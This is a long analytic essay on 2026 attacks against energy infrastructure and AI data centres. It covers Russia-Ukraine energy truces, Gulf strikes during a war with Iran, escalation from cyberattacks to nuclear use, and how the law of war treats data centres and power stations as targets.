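At the end of March, Zelensky offered to stop attacking Russian energy sites over Easter if Russia would spare the Ukrainian grid. The war with Iran had pushed up oil prices, and some of Ukraine's allies had hinted that it should hold back. According to Reuters' *Kremlin responds coolly to Zelenskiy idea of Easter energy attack truce* (2026), Moscow said it had seen no detailed proposal and preferred an overall peace deal.

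Trump announced an energy ceasefire prematurely on 14 September, and another on 11 October. He wrote of the second, "Both parties have agreed. Do not break it!", but Zelensky told Axios that it was news to him. Ukraine nevertheless stopped attacking refineries. The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Accuses Russia of Breaking Energy Ceasefire as Kremlin Says Talks Ongoing* (2026) reports that on the first night, Ukrainian drones appeared to avoid refineries while Russia set fire to gas production sites in the Kharkiv region. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov would not say whether a truce would cover anything besides refineries.

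Axios had reported that the deal covered only refineries, according to h.ua's *Зеленський: Україна дві доби не била по РФ, Росія вдарила по 19 областях* (2026). Ukraine had one working refinery, already damaged, while Russia had a large network of them. A truce on refineries alone would have sounded equal, but it would have protected almost nothing in Ukraine and left Russia free to keep bombing the grid. Zelensky said that Russia hit energy sites and other critical infrastructure in nineteen regions during the first two days. Trump said that both sides had broken the ceasefire.

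Washington put most of its pressure on Ukraine. Trump blamed the refinery strikes for high diesel prices, and Zelensky confirmed that American officials had threatened to stop sharing intelligence unless the strikes ended. In an interview published on 15 October, he told the Financial Times that even after he complied, his forces received no American warnings of ballistic missiles and Russian attacks continued. "The block is out. We're done," he said. The Straits Times' *Ukraine resumes strikes on Russian refineries as Zelensky says ‘we’re done’* (2026) reports that a refinery in the Ryazan region was on fire by that morning. Zelensky said he might stop the strikes again even if Russia continued its own, but only in return for more Patriot interceptors, according to Meduza's *‘We’re done’* (2026).

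Peskov claimed the same day that Ukraine had never paused. The Moscow Times' account of the first night and Trump's continued hope that Zelensky would keep to the truce both count against that claim. Russia's position had not changed a week later, according to EconoTimes' *Witkoff Meets Putin on Oslo Talks; Russia Keeps Energy Truce Stance* (2026), although Zelensky was still offering to spare selected Russian sites if Russia stopped attacking Ukraine's grid.

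| Pause | What it covered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 to early 2024, tacit | Energy sites, according to Ukrainian officials | Refinery strikes, then attacks on power stations |
| March to April 2025 | Energy sites, with the start date in dispute | Mutual accusations, then expiry |
| 25 January to 1 February 2026 | Ukrainian infrastructure | Expired; Russia resumed within days |
| September 2026 | Energy sites | Never took effect |
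| 11 to 15 October 2026 | Disputed; perhaps refineries only | Ukraine resumed after Russia did not stop |

Atalan argues in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) that a truce would serve both countries but needs a short list of protected sites, satellite checks and graduated responses to violations. A list would have prevented the October dispute about refineries, and satellites could have tested the rival counts of 2025. Neither would help if one side expects to gain more by continuing the strikes. The Institute for the Study of War thinks the Kremlin expected this when it considered the October proposal, according to NV's *Kremlin rejects energy truce and 60-day election pause* (2026). Peskov has openly described energy as one of Ukraine's weak spots (*Kremlin Calls Energetics Weak Spot of Ukraine and Rejects Ceasefire*).

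### Gas, power and water in the Gulf

The war with Iran reached energy sites within days. On 2 March Iranian drones hit Qatar's gas complex at Ras Laffan, and state-owned QatarEnergy stopped producing liquefied natural gas. On 18 March Israel bombed facilities at South Pars, the Iranian part of a huge gas field shared with Qatar. Within hours Iran made its clearest reply in kind, firing missiles at Ras Laffan, which processes gas from the Qatari part. QatarEnergy's chief executive said the damage had removed about 17% of the country's export capacity and would take three to five years to repair.

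Israel had attacked Iran's South Pars gas field, and Iran responded by attacking a very similar target in Qatar. Israel had no comparable gas complex for Iran to destroy, and Iran evidently hoped that the Gulf states would press Washington to restrain Israel. This partly worked. Trump announced that Israel would not attack South Pars again unless Iran attacked Qatar, in which case the United States would destroy the whole field. For a few days at least, both sides had a stated rule that they could understand.

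Attacks on water plants followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. On 7 March Iran accused the United States of hitting a desalination plant on the island of Qeshm and said that this had set a precedent. The next day Bahrain reported that an Iranian drone had damaged one of its desalination plants. An exchange of strikes on such plants would harm Kuwait much more than Iran, because Kuwait gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination and Iran gets only a small fraction.

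Trump made the largest threat on 21 March, when he gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz or lose its power plants, starting with the biggest. Iran said it would respond by attacking energy and desalination plants across the region. Trump postponed the deadline several times and had not carried out the threat by the ceasefire of 8 April. Although the United States had not attacked Iran's power plants, Iranian strikes damaged power and desalination plants in Kuwait and killed a worker at one of them. In July a strike was reported on the Darkhovin nuclear plant, which was not yet generating electricity.

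Trump may have delayed because the threat of retaliation against Gulf water supplies deterred him, or he may have wanted a bargaining position and never meant to attack. His advisers also had reason to worry about oil prices. The delay is poor evidence for any one of these explanations because it fits them all, but both governments clearly treated a general attack on electricity as a bigger step than the bombing of a gas plant.

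### Whether attacks on power coerce governments

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey interviewed German civilians in 1945 and found that bombing had depressed them but that most had kept working. Morale was little worse in the most heavily bombed towns than in towns bombed less. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) compared air campaigns across the twentieth century and concluded that hurting civilians rarely makes a government yield, and that bombing works better when it convinces leaders their military plans will fail. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter reached a similar result in a 2001 statistical study of air campaigns.

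Thomas Griffith, an American air force officer, studied cases of attacks on electricity from the Second World War to Iraq in 1991 for *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994). He found that losing power had not broken public morale or put decisive pressure on leaders. Armed forces had their own generators and priority for the remaining supply. Griffith thought such attacks could slow arms production, but only in a long war.

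Serbia in 1999 is the usual counterexample. NATO cut power to most of the country that May, and President Milosevic accepted its terms in June. Stephen Hosmer of RAND concluded that the bombing of infrastructure, and the fear of worse to come, was a major reason. But Russia had also withdrawn its support, and NATO was discussing a ground invasion. The terms also required Milosevic to give up control of only one province, Kosovo, and left his country independent.

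Ukraine has so far fitted the general pattern. In a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology two weeks after the first attacks of October 2022, 86% of respondents wanted to continue armed resistance despite the bombardment. By July 2025 Gallup found that 69% favoured negotiating an end to the war as soon as possible. Power cuts may have contributed to that change, but so may casualties, conscription and doubts about American help. People who want negotiations do not necessarily accept Russia's terms, and Ukraine's government has not accepted them after four winters of attacks.

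Russia may also be trying to weaken Ukraine gradually. Oleksandr Danylyuk of RUSI told ABC News that the objective was "cumulative economic damage and urban destabilization". Attacks can achieve that even if they don't persuade anyone in Kyiv to surrender. On 8 November, 600,000 people in the Dnipropetrovsk region had no electricity, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Strikes On Energy Targets Leave 600,000 Ukrainians Without Electricity*. Factories there cannot work normally, and old people may freeze in buildings that rely on electricity for pumps and heating.

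The refinery strikes have probably given Ukraine some leverage. In *«Енергетичне перемир’я»* (Radio Svoboda, 2026), Abramovych calls them a lever that Kyiv will not give up without guarantees. An American official said the White House thought Ukraine's growing campaign might have made the Kremlin more open to a partial air ceasefire, according to Kyiv Independent's *Too soon to comment on new peace initiatives, Kremlin says*. The Kremlin's behaviour in October does not support that view. The strikes had their most visible political effect in Washington, where high diesel prices made an ally's campaign a problem for the president.

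### A grid that also supplies data centres

Ukraine's experience is most directly relevant to rationing. When supply falls short, the grid operator decides who loses power, and Ukraine cuts off households for hours at a time to keep essential facilities running. A shortage in the United States would force a similar choice between homes and data centres. Epoch AI forecasts that American AI data centres will need more power by late 2027 than all of Ukraine needs this winter, so switching them off would reduce demand by a very large amount. A 2025 Texas law already lets the state's grid operator order new data centres off the network in an emergency.

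If the grid operator protected households first, an attacker might be able to stop AI work by damaging the general power supply. If the government decided that computing was vital to the war and protected data centres instead, households would lose power while the data centres kept running. The country might see the same strike on a substation as an attack on an industry in the first case and on the population in the second.

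Spare transformers would matter as much in the United States as they do in Ukraine. Ukraine's allies have donated equipment and sold it electricity, but the United States is too large for its neighbours to supply much of what it might lose. American utilities would also have to compete for new transformers with companies building data centres.

Russia's method would be much harder to copy against the United States. Russia borders Ukraine, fires at it many times a day, and can hit a substation again as soon as crews have repaired it. No adversary could currently do that to the American interior with conventional weapons. A cyberattack or a few saboteurs might cause a serious blackout, but in the illustration above a single attack has no lasting effect, because s returns to zero and repairs catch up. Even Russia's far heavier campaign has not forced Ukraine to give in. An enemy trying to coerce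 the United States by cutting its power would have to expect much stronger retaliation and a weaker effect, because the country has far more power stations.

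## From cyberattack to missile to nuclear weapon

An exchange of attacks on data centres and power supplies could cross two major thresholds, from cyberattacks to missiles and from conventional to nuclear weapons. Surveys and wargames suggest that people are reluctant to cross either threshold, even when the weapons on both sides of it do equal harm. But the United States and Russia reserve the right to use nuclear weapons first, in circumstances that could include a very damaging attack on infrastructure. Governments might also cross the nuclear threshold because they misread an attack or feared losing their own nuclear forces.

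### Cyberattacks and air strikes with equal death tolls

In a survey reported in Good Authority, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans how their country should respond to an attack on critical infrastructure. Each person read about a cyberattack, an air strike or a nuclear attack, with consequences that ranged from mild to severe. When a cyberattack had killed thousands of Americans, 42% supported retaliatory air strikes, compared with 55% after an air strike and 62% after a nuclear attack.

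The gap between cyber and conventional attacks is thus wider than the gap between conventional and nuclear ones, but the second gap is hard to interpret because some people who read about a nuclear attack may have wanted a harsher response than air strikes. Kreps and Schneider concluded that Americans would consider nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack excessive, which would make it hard for a president to threaten such retaliation convincingly.

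In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Kreps and Schneider found signs of a firebreak between cyberattacks and physical force. A firebreak is a strip of cleared land that stops a fire from spreading, and strategists have long used the word for the gap between conventional and nuclear weapons. Why there would be another below it is unclear. It may be because cyberattacks are harder to trace, or because any deaths may come days later, for example when a water supply fails. But according to *Responding to Uncertainty*, cyber and conventional terrorism have similar psychological effects, so the firebreak may not come from a lack of fear.

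*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) likewise cites observational studies, surveys and simulations that found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, perhaps because most cyberattacks do too little damage to provoke it. But Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans support replying to a cyberattack in kind and favour harsher replies as damage and deaths increase.

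People may also react less strongly to hypothetical attacks than to real ones. Barely more than half of Kreps and Schneider's respondents, who were recruited through an online labour market, wanted air strikes after a hypothetical conventional attack that killed thousands. About nine in ten Americans approved of military action in Afghanistan after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people.

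These findings favour cyberattack as the first move for a state that wants to slow a rival's AI project. If the cyberattack gained too little time, the attacker would have to accept failure or use physical force. The victim might also be unable to respond with a cyberattack of its own. Kreps and Schneider note that the effects of cyberattacks are uncertain, and that the United States depends more on computers than an adversary such as North Korea does. If the United States could not do comparable harm with a cyberattack, it might turn to missiles.

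### A wargame about nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that studied the nuclear threshold with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first crisis, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and declared the region its own. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

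The researchers gave some teams a cyber exploit, a hidden way to stop the neighbour from launching nuclear weapons. They told others that the neighbour had one against them. A third group had both the exploit and the vulnerability, and a control group had neither. The results were close to the opposite of what many scholars would expect, which is that the vulnerable teams would be the quickest to use nuclear weapons, for fear of losing the ability to do so.

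| Team's position | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, 9% of teams did, and all of them had an exploit. Players with only a vulnerability often said it made them more cautious, because they could not be sure their own weapons would work. But some teams tried to compensate by letting junior commanders or automatic systems launch the weapons, which would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

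The exploit made teams bolder. More than 80% of the teams that had it used it in the second crisis, although the researchers had described its effects as uncertain. About 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many teams also combined the exploit with air strikes or commando raids on the neighbour's nuclear forces. These results suggest that a government is more dangerous when it believes it can disable an enemy's nuclear weapons than when it fears its own could be disabled.

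Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21% and 11% depends on a few decisions. Nobody played the neighbour, so no team faced a response to its plan. Only 16% of players said they had nuclear expertise. Schneider and colleagues also made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be, to test the worst case.

Neither study can predict how Americans would react to a first missile strike on their own soil. In the wargame, the enemy was a neighbour that had already invaded, and the published survey figures concern attacks that killed thousands. A missile strike on an AI campus might kill only a dozen people. In January 2020, Iranian missiles injured more than a hundred American soldiers at a base in Iraq but killed none, and President Trump did not retaliate with force. He might have responded differently if the base had been in the United States.

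### When the United States says it might use nuclear weapons

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples include attacks on civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems in the United States or allied countries. The department refused to rule out using nuclear weapons first and kept some ambiguity about what might provoke a nuclear response. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Posture Review Calls for Changes to Nuclear Arsenal* interpreted the wording to cover a debilitating cyberattack or serious damage to the power grid. An AI campus is also infrastructure, but the department did not define "significant" or "strategic", so it is unclear whether an attack on one would qualify.

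The Biden administration narrowed the language but kept the option of a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (2022), the declaratory policy (the government's public statement of when it might use nuclear weapons) no longer mentions infrastructure. It describes deterring nuclear attack as the "fundamental role" of nuclear weapons. But according to FAS's *The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, the full review said that these weapons also deterred "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks".

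The second Trump administration decided not to write a new nuclear posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told the Senate in March 2026 that the first Trump administration's declaratory policy was "very good" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *U.S. Won’t Update Nuclear Posture Review*, 2026). The Pentagon began a narrower study of nuclear strategy instead (Liang, *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers*, 2026). In August, Colby said he had no change of policy to announce and that the study would remain secret (Breaking Defense, 2026). Foreign governments therefore have to rely on the older documents, and the 2018 wording is probably the best guide.

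The administration does want to change the weapons available. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reports that the study will recommend more options for limited nuclear use, probably through shorter-range and less powerful weapons. Colby argued that a president might refuse to use the existing strategic options because the consequences would be "way out of proportion" to the dispute. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, said that more tactical weapons would make an enemy less willing to use its own. Having more of them might also make a president more willing to use one, since a small weapon could look like a proportionate reply to a large conventional attack. In September, according to *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), Colby said the Pentagon was increasing the president's options for responding to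 "a nuclear contingency". That wording leaves unclear whether the new weapons are also for use against an enemy that has not used nuclear weapons.

The United States also promises not to use nuclear weapons against countries that have none and comply with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran cannot rely on this promise, because Washington disputes that Iran complies. In 2018 the United States reserved the right to change the promise if non-nuclear strategic weapons spread or improved.

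### Russian and Chinese nuclear policy

President Putin approved the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* in November 2024. The 2020 version allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* reports that the new version requires only a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus.

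Two other conditions in Russia's nuclear doctrine could matter in an exchange over infrastructure. Mark Schneider quotes the first in *The Implications of Russia's New Nuclear Doctrine* (2025): an attack on important state or military infrastructure whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. An American strike on Russian electricity or communications might meet this condition even if it hit no nuclear weapons. The second is reliable warning that large numbers of aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off and are crossing the Russian border.

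Russia has not applied these conditions strictly. Ukraine has repeatedly sent more than a hundred drones across the border in a night, and in June 2025 it destroyed Russian bombers built to carry nuclear weapons. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* judged in 2024 that Moscow was lowering its declared threshold for using nuclear weapons, but that the danger of their use in the war had not increased. So far this has proved right. Putin can still decide against using nuclear weapons in the situations where the doctrine allows it.

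When China first tested a nuclear weapon in 1964, it promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and it has repeated the promise ever since. Taken literally, the promise rules out a nuclear response to the conventional destruction of every data centre in China. Foreign governments doubt that it would hold in a desperate war. The Pentagon has noted in its annual reports on Chinese forces that some Chinese officers want exceptions for conventional attacks that threaten the survival of China's nuclear forces or its government.

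*The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a 2004 textbook for China's missile force, discusses lowering the threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy with superior conventional weapons attacks nuclear power stations, large dams or major cities. This passage concerns threats rather than use, and a textbook is not government policy. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, who interviewed Chinese experts for *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (2015), found little sign that China was about to abandon its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. They thought China might deliberately leave some doubt about how it would answer a conventional attack on its nuclear forces. An American campaign against the power supply of Chinese AI could be riskier than one against the server halls, because it might include nuclear power stations or large dams, which the textbook mentions.

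### An attack that counts as strategic

Whether an attack on AI infrastructure counts as strategic would probably depend on its size. The loss of one campus would be a disaster for its owner but would not delay a determined rival for long. The loss of several dozen would cause a long delay, but it would also be a national disaster, which makes such an attack the easiest to call strategic. An attack small enough to avoid any risk of a nuclear reply would therefore tend to gain little time.

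This calculation could change if American leaders believed that one campus was about to produce superintelligence, because they might see its loss as the loss of the country's future. The same belief in the site's importance would have led the attacker to bomb it.

Even after a very large attack, a president would have strong reasons not to use nuclear weapons. The United States could do enormous damage with conventional weapons, and a nuclear strike on China or Russia could lead to nuclear retaliation against American cities. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, warned in 2000 of a "commitment trap", in which a president who has hinted at a nuclear response feels obliged to carry it out. The vagueness of American policy reduces this pressure, because no president has promised a nuclear response to the loss of any particular building.

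No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though several nuclear-armed states have recently suffered conventional attacks at home. In June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel, which has never officially admitted to having nuclear weapons. The missiles killed about thirty people and hit an oil refinery and a scientific research institute. Israel replied with conventional weapons. A month earlier, India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, bombed each other's air bases and then agreed to stop. The Gulf war of 2026 also remained conventional, although Iran attacked American forces and data centres for months.

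These cases suggest that automatic escalation from missiles to nuclear weapons is unlikely, but they are less reassuring about a war between the United States and China. Iran and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and their attacks did not threaten to defeat Israel or Russia. India and Pakistan fought for only four days. None of these countries tried to destroy most of another's leading industry, as an attacker would have to do to stop an American AI project for years.

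### Attacks that touch nuclear command

A smaller attack could lead to nuclear use if the victim thought its nuclear forces were the target. Nuclear and non-nuclear forces often share satellites, communications or power, so an attack meant to weaken the conventional forces may also weaken the victim's ability to launch or control nuclear weapons. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this entanglement. His *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which can detect both conventional and nuclear missiles. China might attack them in a conventional war to help its missiles get past American defences, but Washington could see this as preparation for a nuclear strike.

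Commercial computing could create a similar problem. Since 2022, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have held a joint Pentagon contract for cloud services at every classification level. The United States is also replacing analogue equipment in its nuclear command system with digital technology, which Schneider and colleagues estimate will cost more than $77 billion. There is no public evidence that any commercial AI campus carries nuclear orders, but the Pentagon would not announce it if one did, so an attacker could not be sure that its target did not.

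American military bases buy most of their power from commercial utilities, so an enemy that attacked a region's power supply to shut down its data centres might also force nuclear bases there onto backup generators. Commanders would then have to decide whether this was a side effect or the purpose of the attack.

Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, warns that a victim could mistake cyber espionage for an attack, because the same intrusion can serve both purposes. Malware aimed at an ordinary military network could also spread by accident to a nuclear one, and a state might blame its opponent for something a third country had done. In each case, leaders who believed they were about to lose their nuclear weapons would feel pressure to use them first.

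Disabling nuclear command from a distance is very difficult, however. Lindsay (2019) stresses how hard it is to gain access to these systems and control them covertly, although he too worries about confusion in a crisis. Governments build nuclear command with several independent channels because they expect an enemy to attack it. The United States should still be able to retaliate after losing a cloud site or a power line, and a president who knew that would have little reason to hurry. In the wargame, the players who feared for their command systems were also more cautious about using nuclear weapons.

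In May 2024, Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar in southern Russia used to detect nuclear missiles, and the attack on Russia's bombers followed a year later. Both threatened Russia's nuclear deterrent more directly than an attack on a commercial data centre probably would, yet Russia responded with conventional weapons each time. But Russia knew that Ukraine could not follow up with a nuclear strike. If the drones had been American, Moscow might have feared that the damage to the radar was the start of a nuclear attack.

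### Missiles with unknown warheads

Some missiles can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and radar cannot show which is inside. In 2018, the U.S. Department of Defense described China's DF-26 as a precise, nuclear-capable missile for attacking targets on land or at sea, and China also has a conventional version. The DF-26 cannot reach the American mainland, but a longer-range missile would raise the same problem. Because China's main intercontinental missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, are nuclear weapons, Delaney doubts that the United States could recognise a conventional strike with one.

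An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a president might have only a few minutes of that time to decide how to respond. For much of its flight, a missile aimed at a data centre might seem to be heading for a military base in the same region. An attacker that wanted to destroy dozens of campuses at once would have to launch a large salvo, which is the kind of attack most likely to look like a nuclear first strike.

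In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some of the Trident missiles that American submarines carry for nuclear war. Congress refused to pay for the plan, partly because Russia might mistake a launch for a nuclear attack. Cruise missiles may raise a similar problem. The ones that American ships and submarines now fire are all conventional, but Liang reports that the navy plans to field a nuclear version by 2032. If the United States then fired cruise missiles at Chinese data centres, China could no longer assume that they were conventional.

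False alarms have brought leaders close to such a decision. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a scientific rocket from Norway and thought it might be a submarine-launched missile. President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The two countries were not at war or in a crisis, which made an innocent explanation easier to believe.

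A government with secure nuclear forces can wait until a missile lands before deciding how to respond. American submarines at sea would survive a strike on the mainland, so the president would lose little by waiting, although the United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles promptly. Waiting also works in practice. Since 2022, Russia has fired thousands of missiles at Ukraine, including types that can carry nuclear warheads, without causing a nuclear alarm in the West. Russia notified the United States about half an hour before it first used the Oreshnik, a new nuclear-capable missile, in November 2024. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and nobody thought those missiles were heading for America. During a war with China, the president might doubt a similar message, since an enemy planning a surprise nuclear attack would have good reason to send one.

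### Fear of losing the nuclear deterrent

A state might also use nuclear weapons because it feared that a rival's AI would soon make its arsenal useless. Superintelligence could in principle help its owner find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, break into command networks or build much better missile defences. A government that expected this might prefer to act while it could still retaliate. An accurate forecast, or one that merely seemed convincing, could lead it to do so even if it had not misread anything.

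Only a very pessimistic forecast could justify nuclear war. China had roughly 600 warheads in 2025. If an AI-assisted attack destroyed 95% of them, about thirty would remain. It would have to destroy 99.8% to leave only one. Delaney adds that a state can keep its nuclear command off outside networks, which protects it from most hacking. He also doubts that a speculative attack in which tiny drones block the missiles' launch mechanisms would stop every missile.

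A threatened state also has much safer choices. It can build more warheads, hide more of them at sea or sabotage the AI project by conventional means. A nuclear first strike would immediately bring about the disaster its leaders feared. States have rejected preventive attacks even when the odds were better. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied ways to destroy China's nuclear programme before its first test, but President Johnson decided against an attack.

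Fear of an AI-assisted attack on a country's deterrent could still make an accidental war more likely. To guard against such an attack, the government might let local commanders launch without orders from the capital, or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors reported incoming missiles. Some of the vulnerable teams in the wargame made similar choices. These changes could turn a false alarm into a launch instead of a few tense minutes.

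The leading country may be at least as dangerous as the one falling behind. In the wargame, confidence that the enemy could be disarmed led to more nuclear use than fear did. A government that believed its AI could find every enemy missile might act on that belief during a crisis, even if it was wrong. American officials do not speak as if they expect such an advantage soon. Colby said in August that because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Washington has traditionally refused to accept that it is vulnerable to Chinese nuclear weapons, and Liang thinks Colby came close to accepting it. If China believed Colby, it would have less reason to fear American AI.

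### A nuclear burst at high altitude

Delaney ends his list of possible Chinese attacks with a nuclear explosion high above the United States, although he thinks it is the least likely. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates damaging currents in wires and electronics, but its blast and heat would not reach the ground. Delaney ranks this as more severe than small nuclear strikes on individual data centres, even though it might kill nobody directly. It could shut down hospitals, water supplies and transport across much of the country, as well as AI.

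The first part of the pulse lasts less than a millionth of a second and can destroy electronic controls. The final part lasts for minutes and, like a severe solar storm, drives currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat large transformers or make the grid unstable.

Experts disagree about how bad the damage would be. Delaney writes that a small number of explosions could set AI development back by years. The EMP Commission, which Congress created to study the threat, warned in 2008 that the country could lose power and other essential services for months or longer. In 2019 the Electric Power Research Institute, whose members include many utilities, found that one explosion could black out several states, but probably would not cause a long national blackout or destroy large numbers of transformers. Critics replied that the institute had assumed too weak a pulse. Utilities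 also have an interest in a low estimate of the damage, because they would have to pay for much of the protection.

Past nuclear tests provide only limited evidence of how a high-altitude explosion would affect data centres. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. About 300 street lights failed in Honolulu, some 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the city's lights stayed on. Soviet tests over Kazakhstan later that year damaged long telephone and power lines. Modern electronics are more delicate than the equipment of 1962, and the United States relies on them far more. But the short cables inside a metal server rack pick up less energy than a line that runs for hundreds of kilometres. Many AI chips might therefore survive, but the power and cooling controls around them might fail.

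If the higher estimates are right, one or two nuclear weapons could delay American AI for longer than a conventional attack on dozens of sites. If the lower ones are right, the attacker would have started a nuclear war for a delay of perhaps weeks or months. The explosion would also damage satellites in low orbit, including the attacker's own. It would be very risky to hope that Washington would treat the attack as bloodless sabotage, because it would meet almost any definition of a strategic attack and American submarines could still retaliate.

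### Reactors that supply data centres

Technology companies have turned to nuclear power because it is steady and produces little carbon dioxide. Amazon has bought a data-centre campus next to a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the electricity from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner, Constellation, is preparing to restart. An attack on these companies' power supply could release radiation, even if the attacker used only conventional weapons.

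A missile could create a danger without hitting the reactor. Operators can stop the nuclear reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat as its radioactive products decay. A large reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200 just after shutdown and about 15 a day later. The pumps that remove this heat need electricity from the grid or backup generators. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the grid and a tsunami disabled most of the generators, and three reactors melted down.

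Such a release would not be nuclear use in the usual sense, because no nuclear weapon would have exploded. People forced to leave a contaminated city might not care about the distinction, and the victim's leaders might feel free to strike the attacker's reactors in return. The law of war gives nuclear power stations special protection, so the attacker would struggle to present its own strike as a limited reply.

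The war in Ukraine suggests that a radioactive release is far from certain. The Zaporizhzhia plant lost all its outside power at least ten times between 2022 and late 2025, once for about a month, and backup generators kept the fuel cool each time. But by late 2025 its reactors had been shut down for years and produced much less heat than working reactors. Operators of an American plant that had been running until the power failed would have less time to respond. American bombing of Iranian enrichment plants in June 2025 caused no reported rise in radiation outside the sites, but those plants held uranium rather than the far more radioactive fuel of a working reactor.

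Most data centres that use nuclear electricity get it through the grid from plants many kilometres away. An attacker who only wanted to stop the computing could usually hit the server halls or a substation and leave the reactor alone. The risk to a reactor is greatest where a data centre stands beside it, because a missile that misses one could hit the other. That risk would grow if companies built the small reactors they are planning for their own campuses.

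## What the law of war allows

During a war, a state may attack a data centre that is helping the enemy's armed forces if the attack would weaken those forces without doing excessive harm to civilians. It may not attack one merely because the enemy bombed a data centre first. The law permits a few reprisals that would otherwise be illegal, but only under conditions that the tit-for-tat attacks of 2026 almost certainly failed to meet. Separate rules govern whether a state may use force at all, and they give little support to bombing a rival's AI project before the rival has attacked anyone.

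### The test for a military objective

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions, divides all objects into military objectives, which armed forces may attack, and civilian objects, which they may not. Under Article 52(2), a military objective must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The United States and Iran have not joined the Protocol, but they must apply the same definition as customary law, which consists of practices that states follow because they consider them legally binding.

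A data centre is not military by nature, so it normally becomes a lawful target through its present use or its purpose, meaning the use the enemy intends for it. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer from July 2026, warns that attackers can easily abuse the idea of purpose, because almost any building could serve an army one day. Attackers need reliable evidence that the enemy will use the particular building they want to strike. A data centre can also stop being a lawful target. If it processed targeting data last year but now serves only shops, it is a civilian object again, unless there is good reason to expect the military to return.

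The attacker must apply the test to each object separately, so a state cannot declare its enemy's whole computing industry or power network a military objective.

### Data centres with military customers

Suppose an AI campus has eight buildings, and in one of them military analysts share servers with banks and a hospital. Under the prevailing view, that whole building is a military objective, even if the analysts use only a small part of it. The other seven remain civilian objects. The July primer supports a minority view, under which the civilian part of a building keeps its protection if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that. In a server hall, a cyberattack might be able to hit only the military part, but a missile could hardly be that precise.

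To be a target, a particular building has to serve the armed forces, as Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt stress in their March analysis of the Amazon strikes for Just Security. A contract with the military is not enough, and neither is past work. An $11 billion Amazon site in Indiana helped to build Claude, which American forces have used against Iran, but Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept that the legal question is what such a site is doing when it is bombed. Training could make it a target if the work improved a model the military was using at the time, for example by fine-tuning how it classifies objects.

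A company's training run might eventually produce something of great military value, but an attacker trying to stop superintelligence would need evidence that military use was intended. Fear of such use would not be enough. The evidence would be easy to find if a government had taken over the project for its armed forces.

An attacker who is unsure whether a site is civilian must treat it as civilian. This rule is demanding for cloud computing, because even a data centre's owner may not know what its customers are running.

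### Power stations

A power station that supplies a military command centre contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. The same is true of a station that feeds a data centre doing military work. It is harder to show that destroying the station would bring a definite military advantage, because the grid might replace the lost supply or the data centre might run on its own generators.

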